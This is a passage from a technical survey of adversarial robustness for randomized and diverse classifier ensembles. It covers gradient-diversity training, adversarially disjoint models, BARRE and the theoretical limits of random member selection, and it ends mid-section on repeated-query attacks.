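Random switching works best when no perturbation fools two members at once, and a defender can train a pool toward that goal. Boosted adversarial training trains one network, then fits a second to the perturbations that fool the first. Other methods train all the members together, with a loss term that depends on several members at a time. These methods were mostly designed for deterministic ensembles, but Dbouk and Shanbhag point out that a defender can draw members at random from any pool, however it was trained.

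### Pushing gradients apart

Perturbations transfer between members whose gradients point in similar directions. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019), Kariyappa and Qureshi therefore penalize similarity directly. Their gradient alignment loss (GAL) is low when the members' gradients at an image point in different directions, and they add it to the members' average classification loss:

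$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\ell_i(x) + \lambda\,\mathrm{GAL}(x)$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. They expect a low GAL to leave fewer perturbations that fool several members.

Geometry limits how far training can spread the gradients apart. Two gradients can point in opposite directions, with a cosine of −1, but the average cosine over all pairs of $M$ gradients can't fall below $-1/(M-1)$, which is −0.5 for three members and about −0.14 for eight. With eight members at this limit, a perturbation halfway between two of the gradients raises both losses about 65% as fast as direct attacks would. With three members at the limit, under a linear approximation, no direction raises all three losses, but an attacker can raise any two of them half as fast as direct attacks would.

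*Defending Adversarial Examples by Negative Correlation Ensemble* (2022) criticizes GAL for neither aiming at this best possible spread nor balancing the gradients' lengths. A gradient's length affects how much of the budget an attack needs to fool that member. Suppose two members have perpendicular gradients and a direct attack on each needs 75% of the budget. Fooling both then takes 106%, which exceeds the budget. If one member needs 90% and the other 10%, fooling both takes 91%, which is within it.

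Abdelnabi and Fritz (2021) tested a penalty on the angle between gradients alone in *What's in the box?!*, and it performed badly. They trained three CIFAR-10 networks with the classification loss plus the cosines between their gradients. PGD perturbations computed on one network reduced the other two to 21% accuracy. That accuracy had been 30% to 40% early in training, and it fell even though the cosines were still improving. They blame the straight-line estimate of the loss, since on a curved loss surface a network's loss can rise along a direction perpendicular to its gradient.

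TRS, a training method from 2021, aims for dissimilar gradients and also for smooth members, whose gradients change slowly as the input changes. Dbouk and Shanbhag report that the theory behind it requires both for low transfer. A standard inequality shows why. Suppose member $j$'s gradient changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, and the attacker moves a distance $\varepsilon$ along member $i$'s gradient. Then

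$$\ell_j(x+\delta)-\ell_j(x)\;\le\;\varepsilon\lVert g_j\rVert\cos\theta_{ij}+\tfrac{1}{2}\beta\varepsilon^2$$

The first term is the straight-line estimate and the second allows for curvature. Suppose a member has a loss of −1.5 and gives a wrong answer once its loss passes zero, and the budget is 0.5. If the gradients are perpendicular, the first term is zero and the second is $0.125\beta$, so the member is safe if $\beta$ is below 12. There is no guarantee for larger $\beta$. Smoothness alone isn't enough either, because with a high cosine the first term can be large enough to cause a wrong answer without any curvature.

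This inequality covers only perturbations that follow one member's gradient, so it doesn't rule out a single perturbation that works against every member. If three members' gradients are perpendicular and equally long, moving along their sum raises each member's loss 58% as fast as moving along that member's own gradient.

### Wrong labels and fragile features

ADP, which Pang and colleagues proposed in 2019, leaves each member's top output score alone, to protect accuracy, and rewards differences in how the members distribute the remaining probability. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes ADP's extra training term as increasing the lower scores' entropy, which measures how evenly they are spread.

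Suppose three members each give an image of a cat a 70% probability of being a cat. If they all give the other 30% to "dog", an attacker has to shift 20 percentage points from cat to dog to bring their average output to a tie. If one member gives its 30% to dog, another to deer and the third to frog, each wrong label averages 10%, and the attacker has to shift 30 points. Spreading the wrong labels this way makes a deterministic ensemble that averages the outputs harder to fool. A randomized ensemble doesn't get this benefit, because it uses one member at a time. Each member still reaches a tie after a 20-point shift, and any wrong label counts as an error. ADP could help a randomized ensemble only indirectly, if the image changes that push one member toward dog conflict with those that push another toward deer.

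*DVERGE* (2020) targets the fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues described. Take an image $x_s$ of a dog and an image $x$ of a cat. The defender changes the dog image slightly until one of member $j$'s internal layers responds to it much as it does to the cat. The result, $\tilde{x}_j$, still looks like a dog but contains fragile features that member $j$ associates with the cat. The defender then trains the other members to call it a dog. As *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023) sets out, the training minimizes the following for each member $i$:

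$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j\neq i}\ell_i\big(\tilde{x}_j,\,y_s\big)\Big]$$

Here $y_s$ is the label of $x_s$, and the average is over randomly chosen images and layers. An earlier form of the objective also included the ordinary classification loss, which is probably unnecessary because the altered images still have their correct labels. Each member learns to ignore the others' fragile features, but the sum leaves out $j=i$, so the training does not discourage a member from relying on its own.

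### Adversarially disjoint models

Abdelnabi and Fritz penalized transfer itself. They imagine a vendor who trains several networks for one task and ships one at random with each copy of a product, or holds some back and releases them when attackers start to break the current one. An attacker who buys a copy has full access to one member. The vendor draws a member once per copy and not once per query, but the defense depends on the same property of the pool. Their training minimizes

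$$w_1\sum_i \ell_i(x) + w_2\sum_{i<j}\cos\theta_{ij} + w_3\sum_{i\neq j}\max\big\{\ell_i(x+\varepsilon_1 g_j)-\ell_i(x),\,0\big\}$$

plus a fourth term. The third term moves the image along member $j$'s gradient and penalizes any increase in member $i$'s loss. The fourth does the same with a smoothed version of the gradient's sign, to match attacks that limit each colour value separately. With three members and no cosine term, the members that the attacker had not targeted kept 85.9% accuracy. Accuracy was highest, at 96.2%, when Abdelnabi and Fritz used the cosine term for about the first eight passes over the training data and then dropped it.

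They consider three attackers. The static attacker has one member and doesn't know that there are others. The skilled attacker also has one member but knows about the rest, and therefore chooses attacks that transfer well. The oracle attacker has one or more members and attacks them jointly. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the first two, with a budget of about 8/255. The skilled attacker's method here is a momentum attack, a relative of PGD that accumulates gradients over its steps:

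| | Disjoint, 3 members | Disjoint, 8 members | Adversarially trained, 3 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 94.1% | 93.5% | 85.2% |
| Members not attacked, PGD | 95.8% | 89.9% | 59.0% |
| Members not attacked, momentum attack | 96.2% | 83.7% | 34.4% |
| All members, PGD | 63.9% | 78.7% | 54.5% |
| All members, momentum attack | 64.1% | 73.2% | 30.7% |

The last two rows show the accuracy a uniform random draw would have if the attacker always targeted the same member. Accuracy rises with pool size because the attacked member receives one query in eight instead of one in three. Against these attackers, the disjoint pool does much better than the adversarially trained one.

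Some members classified perturbed images more accurately than unaltered ones. The figures may leave out images that the members mislabeled before perturbation. Otherwise the perturbation must make images easier to classify, which is possible because the attacker computes it from the correct label. Members trained against each other's gradients may have learned to recognize the pattern and infer the label from it. This would protect them only against perturbations with that pattern.

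The oracle attacker ran PGD on the averaged logits of the members it could access. In a pool of four, PGD on any one member left the others between 89% and 96% accurate. An attacker with access to two members fooled both on every image, but the other two kept more than 90% accuracy. An attacker with access to all four reduced every member's accuracy to 0.1% or less. A white-box attacker on a randomized ensemble also has access to every member, so random switching among these four networks would give almost no protection against that attacker.

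Abdelnabi and Fritz also tried a version of this attack that averages the gradients of the members' losses. It was much less effective, so an evaluator who tried only that version would have overestimated the pool's robustness.

### Diverse pools under stronger attacks

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues defeated thirteen defenses, including ADP, which they broke by attacking the ensemble as a whole. Dbouk and Shanbhag also list EMPIR, which gets its diversity from storing members at very low numerical precision, as broken. Dbouk and Shanbhag then tested the newer methods as randomized ensembles.

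One test of DVERGE used three published ResNet-20 networks for CIFAR-10 and drew each with equal probability. Each network was about 87% accurate on perturbations made for the others and 0% accurate on perturbations made for itself. If attacking one member were the best attack, the ensemble would be about 58% accurate. PGD on the averaged losses lowered accuracy to 43.36%, close to the 45.66% of a single adversarially trained ResNet-20 under PGD. ARC, which attacks the members in turn and checks their actual predictions, lowered the ensemble's accuracy to 14.88%, compared with 42.36% for the single network under ARC.

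If no perturbation within the budget made two members wrong at once, at least two of the three would be right on every image, and accuracy could not fall below 66.7%. ARC reduced accuracy to 14.88%. Although perturbations made for one member rarely fooled another, this result means that for at least 77% of the images, ARC found a perturbation that left at least two members wrong. For at least 55% of the images, all three were wrong. These shares include images that a member already mislabeled without any perturbation.

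Dbouk and Shanbhag also tested three-member pools trained with ADP and TRS. Again, each member was robust to perturbations made against the others but not to those made against itself, and ARC lowered accuracy more than averaged PGD did. The gap between the two attacks was large for TRS and DVERGE.

Training for dissimilar gradients can widen this gap, because it makes the members more like the two linear classifiers with perpendicular gradients, where the averaged attack fooled neither. The problem gets worse as the pool grows. With two perpendicular gradients of equal length, the averaged attack fools neither member if a direct attack on each needs more than 71% of the budget. With three, the threshold drops to 58%. Each member can still have as many errors as before, and an attack that follows its own gradient can still find them. Dbouk and Shanbhag name GAL and TRS as methods that could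 artificially boost measured robustness in this way.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Kariyappa and Qureshi say that a large $\lambda$ makes the ensemble more robust but lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. The disjoint models lose much less accuracy. An ordinary network of the same type classified 94.1% of unaltered images correctly, and the eight-member pool scored only 0.6 points lower.

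Keeping the drop in accuracy that small took some care with larger pools. When Abdelnabi and Fritz trained five members against each other in all pairs, accuracy fell to 91.3% on unaltered images and 87.9% on perturbations made for other members. Adding a fifth member to four frozen ones gave similar results, at 90.5% and 88.7%. Applying the transfer terms to only three randomly chosen members at each training step gave better results, at 93.7% and 95.1%.

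The loss of accuracy is also small because the training doesn't make each member robust on its own. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about nine points, but each network then got about half of the images right under a direct PGD attack, while a disjoint member gets almost none right. Abdelnabi and Fritz leave open whether a pool can have both robust members and low transfer of attacks between them.

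### Ensemble studies from 2026

Recent papers still often test an ensemble with perturbations made for only part of it. In *CEAR*, Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026) train five networks with different amounts of random noise on the images and have them all vote, rather than drawing one at random. With a budget of 0.03 on CIFAR-10, attacks succeeded 46.0% of the time, compared with 60.1% for an earlier ensemble called SWEEN and 96.6% for a single network. But they computed each perturbation on one network at a time, so the two ensembles faced only transferred perturbations while the single network faced a direct attack. They also add noise at query time to obscure the gradients, which makes it even more necessary to test an attack on the whole ensemble.

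The paper has a second kind of result that does cover the whole ensemble. In randomized smoothing, the system classifies many noisy copies of an image and answers with the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the ensemble gives the top label to at least a share $p$ of noisy copies, no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 97.7\%$, $R$ is 0.5, equivalent to changing every colour value by a little over two steps out of 255. The guarantee holds with high probability, since $p$ is an estimate from samples, but it doesn't depend on the attack.

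At this radius, Sadig and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer on 51% of CIFAR-10 images by having five networks vote, compared with 46% for SWEEN and 37% for one network. All five were trained with the same noise level. Varying the noise to make them more diverse lowered the figure to 45% or 49%, depending on how they voted. At a radius of 0.75, however, varying the noise raised the best figure from 31% to 36%.

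Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, did attack the whole pool, but only with a black-box attack. They trained ten classifiers on different subsets of the input features and drew about a third of them at random for each query. The attacker saw only the labels and searched along chosen directions for the point where the label changed. The attack succeeded 32.49% of the time, compared with 35.63% without the random draw and 100% against a single support vector machine, an older type of classifier. Most of the improvement over the single classifier therefore came from changes other than the random draw.

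The evidence for the random draw is also thin. The data were 600 synthetic points with ten features, half of them labeled malicious. If the attacker started only from malicious points, as the threat model assumes, the difference of three percentage points amounts to at most nine or ten data points. The search was also not designed for random answers, and a single lucky or unlucky answer can mislead it. The members may be less diverse than they seem, because each uses the highest-ranked features from one of three rankings. Subsets from the same ranking are nested, so changing a few top features affects many members.

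In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, Alatawi (2026) found that ensembles did worse than some single models at detecting attacks in network traffic. Alatawi used eight methods to compute perturbations on one feed-forward neural network, then tested them on other models. The ensembles combined nine models, including that network, by voting or by training another model on their outputs. When the test set included perturbed traffic, the ensembles' balanced accuracy, which gives normal and malicious traffic equal weight, averaged 0.87. A single boosted-tree model scored 0.91, and a small neural network scored 0.89.

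PGD perturbations got malicious traffic past the ensembles in this study 98% of the time, even though the attacks did not target the whole ensemble. Alatawi had chosen the nine members for their accuracy on unaltered traffic and had not trained them to differ. Six of the nine scored 0.86 or lower once the test included perturbed traffic, and in such a pool the less resistant members can outvote the most resistant ones.

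Alatawi trained another ensemble on perturbed traffic, and it cut the average success rate to 3%. But the training and test perturbations came from the same eight methods and the same neural network. They left traces that let another classifier identify the method 97% of the time, and an attacker who computed perturbations on the ensemble itself might not leave the same traces.

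## How much random choice can add in theory and in measurement

Training members to fail on different inputs tends to make each one weaker on its own. In *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, Dbouk and Shanbhag worked out exactly when a random draw still beats the best member. Their results hold for any kind of classifier, because they depend only on which members the attacker can fool on each input and which of them a single perturbation can fool together. The results concern true adversarial risk, but anyone who applies them to a real pool has to use measured error rates, which may be too low.

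### Two members

With two members, every input falls into one of five cases. In the table, $\alpha$ is the probability of drawing member 1, and $1-\alpha$ is the probability of drawing member 2. The last column gives the expected error under the most damaging perturbation.

| Within the budget, the attacker can fool | Share of inputs | Example | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either member, but never both with one perturbation | $s$ | 10% | larger of $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$ |
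| Both with one perturbation | $c$ | 35% | 1 |
| Only member 1 | $p_1$ | 5% | $\alpha$ |
| Only member 2 | $p_2$ | 5% | $1-\alpha$ |
| Neither | the rest | 45% | 0 |

Adding up the rows gives the adversarial risk of the ensemble:

$$\eta(\alpha) = s\,\max(\alpha,\,1-\alpha) + c + p_1\alpha + p_2(1-\alpha)$$

A defender who always uses member 1 has a risk of $\eta_1 = s + c + p_1$, and one who always uses member 2 has a risk of $\eta_2 = s + c + p_2$, so $\eta_1 - \eta_2 = p_1 - p_2$.

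Now raise $\alpha$ gradually from 0 to 1. Up to ½, the risk changes at the rate $(\eta_1-\eta_2) - s$, and from there on at the rate $(\eta_1-\eta_2)+s$. If $s$ is larger than the gap $|\eta_1-\eta_2|$, the risk falls until ½ and then rises, so an even draw is best and beats both members. If $s$ is smaller than the gap, the risk moves in the same direction all the way, and the defender should use the better member every time. Setting $\alpha$ to ½ in the formula gives the risk of the even draw:

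$$\eta(\tfrac12) = \tfrac12\,(\eta_1 + \eta_2 - s)$$

In the example, each member has a risk of $10 + 35 + 5 = 50\%$. The gap is zero and $s$ is 10%, so random choice helps, reducing the risk to $\tfrac12(50+50-10) = 45\%$. Suppose member 2 were weaker, and the attacker could fool only that member on 17% of inputs instead of 5%. Its risk would be 62%, and the gap of 12 points would exceed $s$. An even draw would then have a risk of 51%, slightly worse than always using member 1.

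The gain is also limited. The share $s$ can't be larger than either member's risk, so the even draw always has at least half the risk of the weaker member. If one member has more than twice the risk of the other, mixing them can't help. In boosted adversarial training, the second member has no robustness, so the pair can't exceed 50% accuracy under attack unless its first member does. The 61.10% measured with averaged PGD for the ResNet-20 pair therefore can't be its true accuracy under attack. A split of 90% and 10% also couldn't have been the one best choice, since with two members only an even draw can beat both of them.

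### Larger pools

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, extended the two-member condition to pools of any size, even infinite ones. For each input, take the total sampling probability of the members that the attacker can fool separately, and subtract the largest total that one perturbation can fool together. They call the difference the matching penny gap, after a game in which one player wins if two hidden coins match and the other wins if they don't. Written as an average over all inputs, the gap $\pi$ gives

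$$\eta(\alpha) = \sum_i \alpha_i\,\eta_i \;-\; \pi$$

An ensemble's risk is its members' average risk minus the gap. The ensemble beats its best member only if the gap is larger than the difference between the average risk and the best member's risk.

The gap can take any value from 0 to 1. It is 0 when members differ only in strictness, so that one boundary lies inside the other, because any perturbation that reaches the farther boundary also crosses the nearer one. It is 1 for a single input and infinitely many linear classifiers whose boundaries each touch the edge of the perturbation budget at a different point. The attacker can fool any one of them, so each has a risk of 100%, but no perturbation fools two, so a uniform random choice among them has a risk of 0%.

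If all a defender knows is the members' separate risks, sorted as $\eta_1 \le \dots \le \eta_M$, the tightest possible limits are

$$\min_{k}\;\frac{\eta_k}{k} \;\le\; \eta(\alpha) \;\le\; \eta_M$$

An example shows where the lower limit comes from. Let three members have sampling probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. On each input, the attacker can at least fool the likeliest of the members that are vulnerable there. Break the resulting error into layers:

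- The attacker gains 0.2 whenever any of the three members is vulnerable. This happens on at least a share $\eta_3$ of inputs.
- The attacker gains another 0.1 whenever either of the two likelier members is vulnerable, which is at least a share $\eta_2$, since two members can't both have the lowest risk unless their risks are equal.
- The attacker gains a final 0.2 whenever the likeliest member is vulnerable, at least a share $\eta_1$.

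The risk is therefore at least

$$0.2\,\eta_3 + 0.1\,\eta_2 + 0.2\,\eta_1 \;=\; 0.6\cdot\frac{\eta_3}{3} + 0.2\cdot\frac{\eta_2}{2} + 0.2\cdot\frac{\eta_1}{1}$$

The weights 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 add up to one, so this is a weighted average of the three values of $\eta_k/k$ and can't be below the smallest. The same steps work for other probabilities and pool sizes. A pool reaches the limit only if no perturbation fools two members and the members' vulnerable inputs overlap as much as possible.

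Because of the upper limit, a random draw is never worse than the worst member, but a deterministic ensemble that averages scores can be. For example, suppose one classifier answers "positive" when $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$ and another when $x_1 - x_2 \ge 0$, and there are two equally common inputs, $(-1, 2)$ and $(-1, -2)$, both positive. Each classifier gets one input right, by a margin of 0.71, so a random draw is right half the time against any smaller perturbation. Averaging the scores cancels $x_2$ and leaves the rule $x_1 \ge 0$, which gets both inputs wrong even without an attack.

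### Finding the sampling probabilities

With three members, the defender needs to check only ten candidates: each member alone, each pair drawn evenly, all three drawn evenly, and the three draws that give one member probability ½ and the others ¼ each. The last kind is best when two members share a weakness. Suppose that on half the inputs, the attacker can fool either members 2 and 3 together or member 1 alone. On the other half, the attacker can fool member 2 or member 3, but not both at once, and can't fool member 1. Giving member 1 half the queries and the others a quarter each brings the risk to 37.5%, compared with 50% for an even draw among all three or for member 1 alone.

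None of the ten resembles the probabilities that Sengupta and colleagues computed for MTDeep (0.274, 0.061 and 0.665). Those probabilities were best only against a fixed list of three attacks.

For larger pools, Dbouk and Shanbhag use an iterative method that recomputes the attack each time the probabilities change. It starts from an even draw and repeats these steps:

1. Attack the whole pool on every training input, using the current probabilities.
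2. Record the share of inputs that each member gets wrong.
3. Lower each member's probability in proportion to its share of errors, then move the result to the nearest valid set of probabilities.
4. Shrink the step size, and remember the best probabilities so far.

If two members start with probability 0.5 each and misclassify 60% and 40% of the perturbed inputs, a step of size 0.5 lowers their probabilities to 0.2 and 0.3. Adding 0.25 to each gives 0.45 and 0.55, which sum to one. The risk is a convex function of the probabilities, so every local minimum is a global one, and the method converges to the best probabilities if the attack in step 1 always finds the worst perturbation. No known attack does that for deep networks, and a weak attack can make the method favour a member that only looks robust.

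### BARRE

Dbouk and Shanbhag used these results to develop a training method called BARRE. It trains the first member by ordinary adversarial training. Each later member starts as a copy of the previous one and trains on perturbations computed against the whole current pool, including the new member. These later members keep most of their robustness, unlike the second member in boosted adversarial training. They need it because, by the two-member result, mixing works only if the members' risks are close.

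They trained against an averaged form of PGD, although ARC is a stronger attack. Training against ARC instead gave a pool that was more robust on the training images but much less robust on the test images.

They compared BARRE with a simple alternative, a pool of networks that each went through adversarial training separately from a different random start. The table gives robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255 under the randomly ordered attack ARC-R:

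| Dataset and network | Members in pool | One network | Separately trained pool | BARRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 5 | 41.99% | 45.77% | 47.35% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV1 | 5 | 46.22% | 49.57% | 49.91% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 4 | 48.72% | 51.43% | 52.13% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 5 | 17.69% | 19.65% | 21.11% |
| CIFAR-100, MobileNetV1 | 5 | 23.45% | 25.74% | 27.53% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 4 | 24.15% | 26.73% | 26.93% |

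Under attack, the BARRE pools were 2.8 to 5.4 points more accurate than the single network, and they were also more accurate on unaltered images. Most of the gain usually came simply from choosing at random among several robust networks. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a pool of separately trained networks already gave 2.7 of the 3.4 points.

The remaining 0.7 points are less certain. When ARC visited the members in random instead of fixed order, the measured accuracy fell by 1.5 points for this BARRE pool and by 1.0 for the separately trained pool. This minor change to the attack had an effect larger than 0.7 points, so a better attack could shrink or eliminate the difference. The measured gain over a single network is also probably a little too large, since a pool is harder to attack well.

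### Why the gain is small

The members' separate accuracies show how BARRE gets its gain. Each pool in the next table has four ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10, chosen with equal probability. Zhang and colleagues designed MRBoost for deterministic ensembles, but here the defender draws its members at random. The last column estimates the matching penny gap.

| Pool | Average accuracy of members under direct attack | Accuracy of random draw | Difference |
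|---|---|---|---|
| Separately trained | 48.6% | 51.4% | 2.8 |
| MRBoost | 46.3% | 51.8% | 5.5 |
| BARRE | 46.0% | 52.1% | 6.1 |

BARRE raises the benefit of the random draw from 2.8 to 6.1 points, but its members are 2.6 points weaker on average, so the net gain is 0.7 points. The added diversity weakens the later members. Accuracy under direct attack falls from 48.72% for the first member to 43.09% for the fourth.

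Four members with these accuracies could reach at most 85.8% under the general limit, because the weakest has a risk of 56.91% and a quarter of that is 14.2%. The pool is right on only 83.54% of unaltered images, so that is the lower ceiling. Switching raised accuracy from 48.72% to 52.13%, about a tenth of the way to that ceiling. BARRE's members have an average risk of 54% and the pool has a risk of 48%, so nearly nine tenths of the risk remains after the random draw. Common perturbations account for the difference between theory and practice, and training against the whole pool removed few of them.

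The sampling algorithm matters when one member is much weaker than the rest. MRBoost's fifth MobileNetV1 network had 33.40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under direct attack, while the others had at least 39%. The algorithm split all queries evenly among the other four, which raised the pool's accuracy from 48.05% to 48.91%.

### Computing cost

With four ResNet-18 networks, MRBoost and BARRE had nearly the same robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 (52.15% and 52.13%). MRBoost's deterministic ensemble, which averages the networks' outputs, was more accurate on unaltered images (85.07% compared with 83.54%), but it needs 4.4 billion arithmetic operations per query, while BARRE needs 1.1 billion. MRBoost had the same accuracy with only three networks, though, so BARRE's reduction in computation is closer to threefold than fourfold.

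Dbouk and Shanbhag also point out that a larger adversarially trained network can match MRBoost in robustness and computation, so the deterministic ensemble is a weak competitor. BARRE also does well against a single network, which is a tougher comparison. Its five small MobileNetV1 networks, at 312 million operations per query, had 49.91% robust accuracy, while one ResNet-18 had 48.72% with three and a half times as much computation. The ResNet-18 was 1.4 points more accurate on unaltered images.

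The defense requires more storage and more computation in training. Each step of the training attack needs a gradient from every member so far, so the attack takes about four times as much computation for the fourth member as for the first. Training four members this way takes roughly as much computation as adversarially training ten separate networks.

### When a mixture beats every deterministic classifier

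Two theorems compare random choice with any deterministic classifier, not just the pool's own members, and they seem to contradict each other. Pinot and colleagues proved in 2020 that for any deterministic classifier there is a mixture of two classifiers that does better. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved in 2023 that for any randomized classifier there is a deterministic one that does at least as well. Both theorems assume two labels.

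In the theorem of Pinot and colleagues, the attacker incurs a penalty for altering an input. In one version, the penalty is a fixed amount $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 for each altered input, and the attacker maximizes errors minus the total penalty. Given a classifier $h_1$ and the attacker's best response to it, $h_2$ is the best classifier against that attack. The defender uses $h_1$ with a probability $\alpha$ greater than both $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, and $h_2$ otherwise.

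The penalty $\lambda$ for perturbing an input protects the second classifier, because a perturbation that fools only $h_2$ succeeds with probability $1-\alpha$, which is less than $\lambda$, so the attacker loses by making it. A perturbation that fools only $h_1$ now succeeds with probability $\alpha$ instead of always. The range of allowed values for $\alpha$ vanishes as $\lambda$ goes to zero, so the theorem gives no mixture for the usual attacker, who has a perturbation budget but faces no penalty within it. Pinot and colleagues also assume that the attacker doesn't randomize.

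Gnecco Heredia and colleagues assume the usual attacker. A randomized ensemble answers "positive" with probability $h(x)$, the total sampling probability of the members that answer "positive". For any threshold $t$, answering "positive" whenever $h(x)$ is above $t$ is a deterministic weighted vote. They proved that the risk of the randomized ensemble equals the average risk of these votes over all thresholds between 0 and 1, so at least one vote is at least as good as the randomized ensemble.

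Suppose an input's correct label is "negative" and the attacker can raise $h(x)$ to at most 0.6. The random draw then errs 60% of the time. The same perturbation fools every vote with a threshold below 0.6, and no perturbation fools the others, so 60% of the thresholds also fail. The same argument works for positive inputs with the direction reversed.

Their example with linear classifiers shows how much a vote can gain. Half the data is a positive point in the middle, and three negative points to its left, to its right and below it make up a sixth each. The best linear classifiers have a risk of one third. One of them safely separates the middle point from the left one, but it gets the right one wrong and the attacker can fool it on the lower one. Its mirror image has the opposite problem:

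| Point | Weight | Left classifier | Right classifier | Even draw | "Positive" only if both agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle (positive) | 1/2 | safe | safe | 0% error | safe |
| Left (negative) | 1/6 | safe | wrong | 50% error | safe |
| Right (negative) | 1/6 | wrong | safe | 50% error | safe |
| Below (negative) | 1/6 | fooled | fooled, by another perturbation | 50% error | safe |
| Risk | | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0 |

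The even draw beats every linear classifier. The rule that answers "positive" only if both classifiers do has zero risk, but its positive region is a wedge, which no linear classifier can produce. The rule that answers "positive" if either does has a risk of one half, so the average risk of the two rules is one quarter, as the theorem requires.

A vote doesn't always gain this much. Suppose that, for the two members from the five-case table, positive and negative inputs are equally common and divide among the cases in the same proportions. A rule that answers positive when at least one member does errs on 35% of positive inputs and 55% of negative ones, for a risk of 45%. A rule that requires both members to answer positive errs on 55% of positive inputs and 35% of negative ones, so its risk is also 45%, the same as the random draw's. If 60% of the inputs were positive, the first rule's risk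 would be 43%.

The penalty for making an attack explains the difference between the two theorems. Suppose a perturbation to a negative input fools one of two equally likely members, and the penalty is 0.1. If the defense picks a member at random, the attack always incurs the penalty and succeeds half the time, so the attacker's expected gain is 0.4. If the defense uses a fixed voting rule, the attacker knows in advance whether the perturbation will work and attacks only if it does. The gain is then 0.9 against a rule that labels an input positive when at least one member does, and 0 against a rule that requires both, for an average of 0.45. With no penalty, the average gain is 0.5 against both the random choice and the voting rules.

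Whether random choice helps also depends on which classifiers the defender may use. It beats linear classifiers in the example because combining two of them gives a classifier that isn't linear. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved that, for two labels, a randomized ensemble has no advantage over its family if combining any two classifiers by "either" or "both" gives another classifier in the family. The family of all possible classifiers has this property, but networks of one fixed size generally don't. A network large enough to contain both members and the rule that combines them could match the random choice, but it would need about twice the computation per query of running one member. So for two labels and the usual attacker, the advantage random choice can offer over an unrestricted deterministic classifier is that it needs less computation.

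### Three or more labels

The equivalence with votes fails when there are more than two labels. Suppose three equally common inputs with different labels lie at the corners of a triangle with sides of 1.9, and the attacker can move each input a distance of up to 1. The attacker can move any two inputs to the midpoint between them, which is 0.95 from each, but can't bring all three to the same point, since even the centre is 1.10 from each corner.

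A deterministic classifier gives one answer at each midpoint, so it can't protect both corners next to it. At most one of the three corners is safe, so the risk is at least two thirds. Suppose instead that two members both answer with the nearby corner's label where only one corner is within reach. Where two corners are within reach, one member always answers with the clockwise corner's label and the other with the anticlockwise corner's. The attacker can fool either member on every input, so each has a risk of 100%, but no single perturbation fools both. By the two-member formula, an even draw has a risk of $\tfrac12(100 + 100 - 100) = 50\%$, which is below the two-thirds minimum for a deterministic classifier. The example needs three labels, because with only two, two corners of the triangle would share a label and wouldn't conflict.

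Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, studied such conflicts for data made up of separate points. They translated the problem into set packing, the problem of choosing the best collection of sets that don't overlap. They found three structural conditions that the data must meet for randomization to help, and built several datasets on which it significantly lowers the best achievable risk.

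This probably doesn't explain BARRE's gain on CIFAR-10. The triangle needs inputs with different labels that lie within twice the attack budget of each other, which is 16 steps per colour value. Photographs of a cat, a dog and a truck are unlikely to be that close. If no two images with different labels are within that distance, a deterministic classifier with no adversarial risk exists in principle, and random choice helps only because training doesn't find it.

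### Replacing the draw with a majority vote

The 2023 theorem guarantees that some voting threshold does at least as well as the random draw, but that threshold may not be one half. Suppose that on every input the attacker can fool any two of three equally likely members, but never all three. The random draw is then wrong two thirds of the time, and a majority vote is always wrong. If positive and negative inputs are equally common, a vote that answers "positive" when at least one member does has an error rate of 50%, as does a vote that requires all three. If the attacker can never fool more than one member at a time, the majority vote is always right and the random draw is wrong a third of the time.

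For any number of labels, a majority vote can be wrong only if at least half the members are wrong, so its risk is at most twice that of picking a member uniformly at random. This bound is useful when the random pick has a risk of 10%, because the vote's risk is then at most 20%. For the BARRE pool, whose random pick has a risk of 48%, the bound is 96%, so the vote could have almost any risk.

Randomized classifiers that add noise to the input instead of switching between models also have deterministic counterparts. For two labels, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues showed that randomized smoothing with a suitable threshold is at least as robust as classifying the input after adding noise once. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives a general method for removing the randomness from such classifiers while keeping their performance.

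Dbouk and Shanbhag tested a pool of four ResNet-18 networks, trained with MRBoost on CIFAR-10, both by averaging their outputs and by drawing one network at random. Averaging gave 52.15% robust accuracy and 85.07% accuracy on unaltered images, while random choice gave 51.82% and 83.13%. Running all four networks on every query therefore added a third of a percentage point under attack and about two points on unaltered images.

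## Repeated queries, hidden models and pool renewal

Most of the attackers described so far knew every member's weights and had one chance per input. In practice, attackers often can't see the weights but can try many times. A spammer can send the same message through a filter a thousand times, and a car's camera photographs a doctored road sign many times a second. Repeated attempts help the attacker when the defense picks a member at random, because each attempt may reach a different one. Hidden weights help the defender, and so can replacing the pool before the attacker has learned much about it.

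### Trying again

If a perturbation fools members with a total sampling probability of $p$, one query succeeds with probability $p$. The probability that at least one of $n$ independent queries succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A perturbation that fools one of five equally likely members works 20% of the time, but an attacker who sends it ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. Resending an input to a fixed classifier doesn't help the attacker, because the output never changes.

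Cryptographers often define security through a game with stated rules. A game for randomized defenses that allows many submissions goes like this:

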